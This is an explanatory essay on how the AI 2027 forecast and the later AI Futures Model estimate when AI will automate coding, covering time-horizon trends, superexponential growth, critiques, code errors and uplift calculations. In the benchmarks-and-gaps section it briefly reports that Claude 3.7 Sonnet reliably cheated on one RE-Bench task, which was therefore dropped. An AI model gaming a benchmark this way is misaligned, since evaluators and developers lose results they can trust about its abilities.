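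The coding forecast behind AI 2027 uses two methods. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", estimates when AIs will match the best people on a test of research engineering, then adds time for everything the test leaves out.

Most of the inputs are ranges. The forecasters usually gave an 80% interval for a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Its median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, so an interval of 0.5 to 30 months has a median of √(0.5 × 30), or about 4 months. The program draws a value from each distribution, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates.

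### Extending the time-horizon trend

The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the more recent figure rests on few data points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the doubling time was only 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic considered these figures and chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9.

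AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calculates that if horizons doubled every seven months, they would reach a week in 2030 and a year around 2035. A forecast of 2027 therefore depends on a faster trend.

The two forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon an SC needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, with a range from 16 hours to two years. Lifland's was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an SC would have to handle real projects lasting about six months, but METR's tasks were easier than real work because they came with clearer feedback. The people METR timed were also not the best programmers and didn't know the code. On problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. An AI might therefore need a 10-year horizon on METR's scale to manage a six-month project at a company.

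The forecasters also estimated how likely the doubling time was to stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each doubling would take 10% longer. Jurkovic gave these outcomes 50%, 40% and 10%.

### Why the faster curve reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months. If each later one takes 10% less time, the total for *n* doublings is

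S = T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T.

Multiplying every term by 0.9 and subtracting the result from S cancels everything except the first and last terms:

S − 0.9S = T − 0.9ⁿT, so S = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10T. With *T* at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

Ten equal doublings also take 45 months. They lengthen the horizon about a thousandfold, from 15 minutes to 256 working hours, which is almost exactly Jurkovic's requirement for an SC. Under the superexponential rule, the same ten doublings take 29 months, and by month 45 the horizon has passed every finite length. This table applies the three rules to both forecasters' median requirements:

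| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each 10% shorter | All equal | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 29 months | 45 months | 72 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| No limit | Infinitely many | 45 months | Never | Never |

Lifland requires a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve this adds only eight months. That helps explain why both got a median of 2027 from this method.

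The simulation then adds about 4 months for the AIs to become fast and cheap enough to count as SCs, and subtracts about 1.2 months because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

### How AI speeds up its own development

The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The forecasters expected this progress to take fewer calendar months, because AI would help develop its successors long before it could replace programmers.

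They assumed that AI was already making algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start. An SC would make it 8.5 times as fast according to Lifland, with a range of 2.5 to 40, or 5.5 times according to Jurkovic, with a range of 2 to 20. Between those points, the simulation increases the speed-up according to how much of the distance to an SC the AIs have covered. If *p* is the fraction covered, the rule Lifland intended, with his median figures, is

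speed of algorithmic progress = 1 + 0.1 × 75ᵖ.

This gives speedup factors of 1.1 at the start, 1.87 halfway and 8.5 at the end. Compute accounts for the other half of overall progress and doesn't speed up, so the overall speedup at the halfway point is the average of 1.87 and 1, or 1.43.

In the time-horizon method, Lifland's median estimate was that reaching superhuman coders would require roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Under this rule, AIs would make that progress in about 39 months. Most of the time saved comes late, when the AIs are already close to being superhuman coders. The published program mistakenly used a different formula that increased the time saved, and the original results include that error.

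### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of tasks based on the work of engineers at AI companies, such as making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one that AIs could pass by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

The median person scores 0.12 on the benchmark after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, their estimate of the best person's average score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of around 2, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. The simulation uses the forecasters' own ranges for that date instead of the curve. Jurkovic's range was August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters used September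 2025 to January 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job. The forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take to close:

| Remaining gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
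| Vague instructions and no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed and low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation assumes that the gaps are correlated, so if one gap takes unusually long in a run, others are likely to as well. This makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

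The estimate for the first gap repeats the time-horizon calculation over a shorter distance. The others depend much more on judgement. For the lack of feedback, Lifland guessed how much AIs would lose if they could no longer make several attempts and keep the best. He multiplied that by a guess about how much harder real work is, then reduced it by a guess about how much of the problem earlier progress would already have solved. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the three ranges, and the result of 0.8 to 45 months seemed about right to him. Jurkovic drew on some data showing that, on tasks longer than an hour, AIs' best results on METR's messier problems were about seven months behind their results on tidier ones. The lag was 15 months for shorter tasks.

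Lifland later found an error in his estimate for speed and cost. Correcting it would have raised the estimate from 6.9 months to between about 9 and 22 months, depending on which past trend he used.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, raises a more basic objection, that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AIs have closed the old ones. One of the forecasters replied that it had been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would be nowhere near enough, but agreed that the history of such misjudgments was a warning. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The "anything else" row allows for surprises, but its size is a guess, and no existing benchmark can show when AIs have closed most of the listed gaps.

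### Why FutureSearch expected later dates

FutureSearch, the forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, used the same method and got January 2032. Its forecasters roughly agreed with the others about RE-Bench, but Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that they differed over what comes after it.

The biggest disagreement was about feedback. AIs learn from human ratings, from other AIs that imitate those ratings, or from automatic tests. Schwarz found it hard to see how teaching an AI to do a project that takes a person six months could take much less than six months, because the developers would need about that long to produce examples or check the results. FutureSearch also noted that AIs working on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. AIs that rely on constant scoring may do much worse on work that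 nobody can score automatically.

Schwarz also thought that large changes to huge codebases differed in kind from small ones, so a trend in the number of lines would not continue smoothly. He expected the cost of running AIs to fall about tenfold a year, not fiftyfold as in Epoch AI's data. He thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication, since a team of agents has to decide who does what and fit the pieces together.

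These are specific reasons to expect delay, but FutureSearch's numbers are no easier to check than Lifland's. The dates from both methods, with 80% ranges, were as follows:

| Forecast for SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | Not used |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | October 2027 (2025–2044) | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
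| Adjusted for other factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | November 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

A year later, in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the company brought its date forward by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

Lifland trusted the benchmarks-and-gaps method significantly more than the time-horizon method because it estimates the gaps separately instead of allowing for them by requiring a longer horizon. But the public argument was mostly about the time-horizon method, which is simpler and has the strange curve.

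### Is there a reason to expect superexponential growth?

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both methods, based on the forecast's text and code. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a long reply in December, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

titotal's main target was the decision to give 40% or 45% of the probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a few years. The original forecast offered little support for it. One argument was that horizons had recently been growing faster, but this could have been noise or a one-off gain from new training methods. Another was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it really was, so it counted against the forecast. The forecasters accepted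 this and marked the argument as mistaken.

The remaining argument was that a two-month task isn't much harder than a one-month task for someone who can already plan, notice mistakes and break a project into parts. titotal doubted that this applied to AIs, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

The AI Futures Project conceded that its reasoning had been underdeveloped but still defended superexponential growth. Lifland said he should have given it a probability above 45%. He relied mainly on an argument that METR's researchers had also made. If an AI can do every task people can do, however long, with at least an 80% success rate, its 80% time horizon is infinite by definition. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

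One objection is that even a superb AI will sometimes fail, and might fail more often on longer tasks. Lifland answered with a thought experiment about a programmer who works 100 times as fast as normal. If the programmer has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and can recognise a correct solution, 100 attempts give a success rate of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. He acknowledged that the horizon of a superintelligent AI might be finite but extremely long.

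The argument makes it plausible that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but it doesn't establish when that will start. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial when tasks take weeks or months, but seven of the ten doublings in Jurkovic's median case come before the horizon reaches a 40-hour week. When Lifland compared the difficulty of different tasks without looking at what his answers implied, he got a reduction of about 7% per doubling for shorter tasks and 30% for longer ones. By his estimates, the reduction in the 10% rule is too large at first and too small later.

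This objection affects the forecast date. Under Lifland's requirement, replacing the superexponential curve with doublings of equal length adds 36 months, before counting any speed-up from AI. The change matters much less in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, where the horizon only has to grow from about 2.5 hours to about 90. If the first doubling takes three months, the five doublings required take 12 months on the superexponential curve and 15 months with equal doublings.

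### The starting horizon hardly matters

The limit of 10T doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A simulation that starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, with the same first doubling time, still reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months. It needs about 36 extra doublings to reach Jurkovic's requirement, but these delay it by only 15 months. titotal took this as a sign that something was badly wrong with the curve.

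The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. If doublings get easier as AIs improve, a much weaker AI must have a much longer doubling time. For AIs to start at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds and have a doubling time of 4.5 months when they reach 15 minutes, the first doubling would have to take about 16 years.

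That answers the objection as far as the date is concerned, because the starting horizon was known fairly well, and halving it to 7.5 minutes would add only about five months even if the doubling time changed as the reply recommends. The result depends more on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. For Lifland's 10-year requirement, the superexponential curve takes 37 months with his median inputs. It takes 21 or 74 months with the first doubling time at either end of his range, and 51 or 28 months with a reduction of 5% or 15%. Lifland and Jurkovic had estimated the doubling time from short and conflicting trends, and had no data for the 10% figure, which the original simulation treated as certain. In May 2025 Lifland added uncertainty about that figure, which moved his medians by only a month.

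### The fit to past data and a mistake in the code

titotal also ran the simulation backwards to see whether it matched what had already happened. The median superexponential curve missed most of METR's earlier measurements. The speed-up from AI was even less believable, because in 2022 it was about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down.

The AI Futures Project traced both problems largely to one mistake. Lifland had meant the part of the speed-up above 1 to grow exponentially, which is why his rule has the form 1 + 0.1 × 75ᵖ. The program made the entire speed-up grow exponentially instead:

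speed of algorithmic progress = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ᵖ.

The two formulas agree only at the start and the end. At the halfway point, the program gives 3.06 instead of 1.87. Further back in time, the intended formula approaches 1, while the program's formula falls below it. Sixty months of progress take about 31 calendar months with the mistake and 39 without it. In the full simulation, the correction made the median about nine months later.

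With the correction, the superexponential curve fits METR's past data much better. The steady curve fits the earliest points worse, partly because its doubling time is shorter than the long-run average. The AI Futures Project admitted that the better fit was largely luck, since it had published without checking the simulation against past data, which would have revealed the mistake.

In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz welcomed titotal's critique but thought that titotal sometimes expected the forecast to match past data too closely. The AI Futures Project likewise gave little weight to the oldest models, whose horizons of a few seconds came from a different set of tasks. That is reasonable, but it means the past data can't provide much support for the forecast.

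titotal demonstrated this with two curves, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fit METR's measurements about equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other has a horizon of only a few months by then. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited its own blog. It should greatly reduce anyone's confidence in a date from the time-horizon method, whichever curve they prefer.

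### The graph that did not come from the simulation

A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed past models' time horizons and a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder (SC) in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions that included OpenAI's newest models. Alexander wrote that the new results seemed to support one of the team's predictions, while Kokotajlo said it was far too early to tell.

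titotal noticed that the caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, although the simulation used 10%, and that no part of the published code produced the curve. Lifland confirmed that it was only an illustration. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, an error the team had corrected by July.

The AI Futures Project later found that the curve didn't match its caption either. The code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's *logarithm*, which are much larger steps than doublings of the horizon itself. Going from 4 seconds to 16 doubles the logarithm, and the next doubling goes to 256 seconds. As a result, the curve was too high in 2025, although by the start of 2027 it was close to simulation runs that reached an SC that March.

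The team apologised and replaced the graph with one that includes real runs of the simulation. It also argued that the mistake had weakened its case, because new models would have looked more impressive beside the simulation's lower curve for 2025. The team is right about that comparison, but a few new points near a curve are mostly evidence about the current doubling time. They are weak evidence about whether doublings will keep getting shorter, and the AI Futures Project accepts this.

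The simulation never used the graph, so correcting it doesn't change any of the forecast dates. The graph was still a serious mistake in presentation, because readers who saw new results fall on the curve could reasonably think those results tested the forecast.

### Judgement presented as calculation

The S-shaped curve for RE-Bench raised a similar problem. titotal thought the text implied that the saturation date came from the curve, when the forecasters had entered their own ranges for it. titotal also objected to the assumed maximum score of 2. Fitting the maximum to the AI scores alone put it only slightly above what AIs had already achieved.

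The AI Futures Project had the better argument about the ceiling, because some people had already scored far higher than any AI. It disputed that the text was misleading but added a clarification. It largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, blamed a lack of time, and dropped the step from its next forecasting model. The curve had little direct effect on the dates, but it made the method look based more closely on data than it was.

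titotal's broader complaint was that the whole forecast looked more rigorous than it was, and that people shouldn't base major decisions on it. The scenario's front page did warn readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues called predicting superhuman AI in 2027 "an impossible task" and compared it to predicting a third world war. But the forecast as first posted, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, opened with no similar warning about its methods. In December 2025 the forecasters added one, saying that the results relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

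They still defended using such a model. Lifland argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about how soon AI will transform the profession, even if they refuse to give it a number. He preferred a flawed calculation combined with intuition to intuition alone. That is a good reason to publish the calculation, but not to trust its result to within a year or two. Another reason to publish is that titotal could find the mistakes only because the code was public.

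### How far the date moved

In May 2025, a month before titotal's critique, Lifland revised the simulation after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change took better account of diminishing returns, since each further improvement to algorithms takes more research than the last. This made the median in the time-horizon method 13 months later. Lifland also made superexponential growth less likely at first and more likely as horizons lengthen, which added another five months. His overall median went from August 2027 to February 2029 in that method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

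After the mistake that titotal found was also corrected, the time-horizon median became November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project calls this change substantial but normal for such a young field, and argues that 2027 remained a serious possibility.

Both points are fair. Criticism and the resulting corrections moved one method's median by 27 months without any new evidence about AI, which shows how uncertain the date was better than any single objection does. But 30% is still a high probability for an event this important, and the adjusted forecasts had been more cautious from the start. The corrections most weakened the claim that extending the time-horizon trend independently supported 2027.

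## The AI Futures Model and its later versions

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both its old methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. The model still extends METR's time-horizon trend, but only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need. When a company reaches that level depends on how fast its computing power, staff and AI tools improve its software.

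### How compute and labour enter

The developers spread their equations over a long interactive website. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who found the model hard to follow, visited their office and then posted a summary under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong copy of the announcement. In his summary the model is a loop:

1. Effective compute, which stands for the ability of the best AI, is training compute multiplied by software efficiency.
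2. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AIs can do rises along an S-shaped curve.
3. AIs take over those tasks, and human programmers move to the remaining ones.
4. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, as far as the company's computing power allows.
5. Better research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gets more out of each one.
6. The results raise software efficiency, which raises effective compute.

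In the model, the company divides its computing power in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders. The model's developers set the growth rates of the total computing supply and the human workforce in advance.

The third step has a built-in brake, because a shortage of labour on one task holds back the whole project. Suppose AIs do a fraction *f* of the tasks at negligible cost and the human programmers spread themselves evenly over the rest. With the developers' default setting, total coding labour then grows by a factor of

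1/(1 − f)^1.5.

If AIs do half the tasks, the company has the equivalent of 2.8 times as many programmers. If they do 90%, it has the equivalent of 32 times as many. But doubling a team doesn't halve the time a project takes, so the model takes the gain in speed to be roughly the square root of that multiple, which is 1.7 in the first case and 5.6 in the second. The gain in research is smaller still, since experiments also need chips. At the end of 2025, the developers' median estimate was that AI was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many programmers, which made coding about 1.3 times as fast and software progress about 1.1 times as fast.

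The model uses time horizon only to set the level of effective compute at which its S-shaped curve reaches 100% of coding tasks. To find that level, the developers simulate past progress without any help from AI and match each measured horizon with a level of effective compute. They then extend this relationship to the horizon they think an AC needs. Their estimate of today's uplift fixes the lower part of the curve. The curve stops at 100%, but its formula levels off at 105%, because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach it. Kwa called the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

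### Research taste and the last stage

The first of the model's three stages ends with the AC. In the second, AIs catch up with the best human researchers in research taste. Lifland's original median estimate was that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AIs' taste improves as effective compute grows, and they replace any human they surpass. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AIs replace only its weakest researchers, and much faster once everyone relies on the AIs. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

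The developers had no direct measurements of how quickly AIs acquire research taste, so they looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. Kwa also questioned what happens outside that range. Under the model's rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, and he did not know whether research ideas that much better exist.

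In the third stage, AIs do all the research and improve themselves. Whether this becomes an explosion depends on a race between better taste and harder problems. If *S* is software efficiency and *R* is research effort, meaning the number of experiments multiplied by taste, then

growth rate of S = R / S^β.

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If coding and compute stay fixed and taste grows in proportion to S^m, software's growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and growth accelerates until it nears physical limits. If m is smaller, growth slows down.

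With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last when taste is the only thing improving. In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The new estimate is very uncertain, and doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. Progress can be fast even if they don't, because the company keeps adding chips.

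### Why full automation moved three to five years later

With every parameter at Lifland's median, the old time-horizon method put the superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if horizon growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the larger gap, of about five years, as follows:

| Change from the old method | Approximate delay |
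|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. First, the old simulation assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The new model allows for diminishing returns, as Lifland had begun to do in May 2025. Second, the new model assumes that AIs speed up research less before they become superhuman coders. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the programming mistake that titotal's critique had exposed, and the other half from choosing a more cautious curve.

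Very little of the delay came from new evidence about AI. The developers attribute 0.6 years of it to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than they expected, and say that better modelling changed their views more than new data did. The new date was more carefully reasoned than the old one, but there was still little evidence to confirm it. It was also fairly close to Lifland's April 2025 median of 2030, and he was glad that he had allowed for unknown mistakes in his model.

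### One parameter and two decades

The model has 33 parameters, and the date of the AC depends mainly on three that describe time horizons: the current doubling time, the horizon an AC needs, and a number *d* that sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. If *d* is 1, all doublings are equally hard, while at the default value of 0.92, each doubling takes 8% less growth in effective compute than the last.

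METR found that changing *d* alone could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. In a similar test reported in the LessWrong post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 moved the date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters chosen to give a date in 2027, raising *d* from 0.85 to 1 delayed superintelligence by seven years.

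A simplified calculation shows how the three parameters interact. It assumes that the best AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, that a working year has 2,000 hours, and that effective compute grows steadily. The table gives the number of months until AIs reach the required horizon:

| Horizon required | First doubling 5.5 months, d = 0.92 | 5.5 months, d = 1 | 4 months, d = 0.92 | 4 months, d = 1 |
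|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 years | 45 | 69 | 32 | 50 |
| 125 years | 53 | 99 | 39 | 72 |

In December 2025, Lifland's median requirement was about 125 years and Kokotajlo's was three years. With a 5.5-month doubling time, moving *d* to 1 delays the forecast by almost four years under Lifland's requirement and by two years under Kokotajlo's.

The delay is longer in the full model because effective compute doesn't grow steadily. The developers expect growth in chips and staff to slow, so they expect slower progress toward an AC if it hasn't arrived by about 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) illustrates how large this effect can be. It assumes that horizons grow in proportion to compute, and under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, AIs reach a one-month 80% horizon seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

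Nobody has good data on *d*, and the time horizon measure becomes vague at the lengths that matter. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can replace someone who works alone for three years. METR can't tell which from its data, because none of its tasks involve repeated interaction with a person.

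The case for a *d* below 1 also depends on why long tasks are hard. If they mainly require more skill, a sufficiently capable AI could do tasks of any length. If they are hard because they have more steps, even a small risk of an irreparable mistake at each step keeps the horizon finite. For example, an AI that makes such a mistake on one step in 1,000 falls below 80% success after about 223 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles that number, which produces ordinary exponential growth. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that METR's longer tasks are harder in both ways, so the trend mixes two abilities that may grow differently.

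A reader of the December announcement also objected that even if horizons are bound to become infinite, this only reflects how the measure relates to ability and gives no reason to think that AIs will become capable sooner. One of the developers replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do all of a company's coding. That is true, but it makes the required horizon hard to separate from the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo noticed this when he tried *d* = 1 and got an AC in 2034 instead of 2029. He wasn't sure he should have left his other parameters unchanged, since a horizon that grows exponentially forever must mean something different from one that reaches infinity. Someone who believes in *d* = 1 has good reason to require a horizon far shorter than 125 years. METR's two-decade range is a real property of the model, but some of it comes from combinations of parameters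 that few people would defend.

### The changes of April 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the first revision to the model, changing its numbers but not its structure. It switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, because the new version showed a faster trend and the latest models had continued the rapid growth seen since 2024.

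Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together, the changes made his median forecast for an AC's arrival about a year and a half earlier.

Most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came from the shorter doubling time. In the simplified table, with *d* at 0.92, reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves his forecast about 12 months earlier, and the lower requirement then moves it only two or three months more. The evidence for the shorter doubling time is also much better than the evidence for the lower requirement. Kokotajlo had said in December that the speed-up since 2024 might be temporary, since companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base and couldn't continue at that rate. Three more months of fast growth counted against that explanation, but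 were too short a period to rule it out.

Kokotajlo's reduction of the required time horizon is harder to assess. He had already relied partly on Opus 4.6 to shorten the doubling time, and he used it again to lower the requirement. He could defend this if the model was more useful in practice than its measured horizon suggested. But no one has measured how a horizon of one year, or three, relates to a company's willingness to dismiss its programmers.

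### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the forecasters regarded this as a serious weakness, because it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. In the new version, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an AC needs, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading AI developer's revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines the results, and uplift gets the most weight.

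They prefer uplift partly because they find it easier to say what uplift an AC would produce than what time horizon it would have. They also expect growth in uplift to stay closer to an exponential, so the forecast depends less on a parameter like *d*. They concede that time horizon is easier to measure.

The uplift method uses the same S-shaped curve as before. To draw it, the developers need today's uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the level of ability at which AIs can do all of those tasks. With the other two methods, they estimate that level by extending a trend. With the uplift method, they calculate it from the curve and the current growth rate of uplift.

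The revenue method assumes that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as it had so far. At the model's current pace of 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold each year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold. They also guessed how much the leading developer would be earning when it first had an automated coder (AC).

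Several readers of the AI Futures Project's post trusted revenue least. A company can sell more of the same service without getting closer to an AI that works without programmers, and competition can hold prices down even when the models are very capable. The developers acknowledge related problems, such as changes in profit margins and in the share of chips that serve customers. One advantage of revenue is that accountants can measure it without deciding what counts as a coding task.

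The August version also corrected two errors that had made simulated progress too fast. In the earlier version, a company could benefit from better algorithms without first training a new AI with them. The earlier version also treated today's progress as happening without AI's help, so it counted some of that help twice.

### The uplift calculation by hand

Alongside the full model, the forecasters published a version with only three parameters. It extends *uplift minus one*, because an AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1 and the gain is whatever lies above that. If *u* is the uplift now, *U* is the uplift of an AC, and the gain doubles every *D* months, then

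months until the AC = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (the uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder (AC). The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that takes about 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

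Anthropic's staff had reported larger gains. In an internal survey in April 2026 their average estimate of their uplift was 4, and the forecasters derived a doubling time of about 3.6 months from such surveys. With those figures the gain has to grow from 3 to 19, which takes only 2.7 doublings, or just under ten months. The AC then arrives in June 2027, almost a year earlier. The table changes the inputs separately:

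| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift of an AC | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 20 | 10 | June 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |

The required uplift has the least effect on the forecast. Kokotajlo chose 20 instead of the full model's median of 32 because companies can use AI for coding even when it is less efficient than people, which the model does not account for. This choice changes the forecast by less than four months. Even a requirement of 100 would add only a year.

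This partly answers a reader who asked how a speed-up could show that a company no longer needs programmers. If programmers using AI are 32 times as fast but the AI can do nothing without them, dismissing them stops the work. One of the developers replied that AIs are taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair indication of how much remains. The reader thought that managers might be able to do without programmers well before uplift reaches 32, or that the best programmers might pass 32 long before managers could do without them. Either is possible, and the threshold is less clear than the forecasters suggest, but even a large error in it would change the result of the calculation little.

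The forecast is much more sensitive to errors in the current uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as a rough lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. With his median values for the other inputs, the predicted date for the Automated Coder (AC) varies from September 2027 to spring 2030 across that range. He also chose the doubling time partly by judgement. The surveys implied less than 4 months, but he settled on 5 out of respect for Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

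The full model gives somewhat earlier dates than the simple calculation. According to figures a reader copied from the project's website, the uplift method made up about half of Kokotajlo's forecast and gave a median of October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. In the full model, AI speeds up its own development, and the gain from AI doubles faster as full automation approaches.

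### METR's smaller model

Kwa had already tried to do without time horizons in February 2026. His model for METR has 8 parameters, took about 15 hours to build and write up, and forecasts the share of all AI research and development that AIs can do. It treats coding and research taste as one skill. Its two equations are

rate of change of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

and

f = 1/(1 + (E₀/(C × S))^v).

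*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of the work that AIs have automated. *E*₀ is the effective compute at which AIs can do half of that work, and *v* sets how quickly further progress automates the rest. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β again measures how much harder improvements become.

In the first equation, people work only on tasks that AIs can't do. If AIs do half the work, twice as many people are available for each remaining task, and if they do 99%, 100 times as many are available. Research output rises much less, because labour is the less important input. With α at about 0.21, in the middle of Kwa's range, 100 times the labour multiplies research output by only 2.6. Most of the growth comes from the supply of chips.

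A rough calculation reproduces his result. Kwa assumed that AIs could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. The midpoint, 37.5%, corresponds to odds of 0.6 to 1. Automating 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, which are 165 times as high, so the natural logarithm of the odds must rise by 5.1. In the middle of Kwa's range for *v*, each unit of that rise requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 2.85, for a total of about 14.6. He assumed that efficiency was growing fivefold and compute 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year and its logarithm was rising by 2.56. At that rate, a rise of 14.6 takes 5.7 years, which puts 99% automation in late 2031.

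The full calculation has a median of 2032. Automation speeds up research, but compute grows more slowly after 2029. By 2035 most runs have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output.

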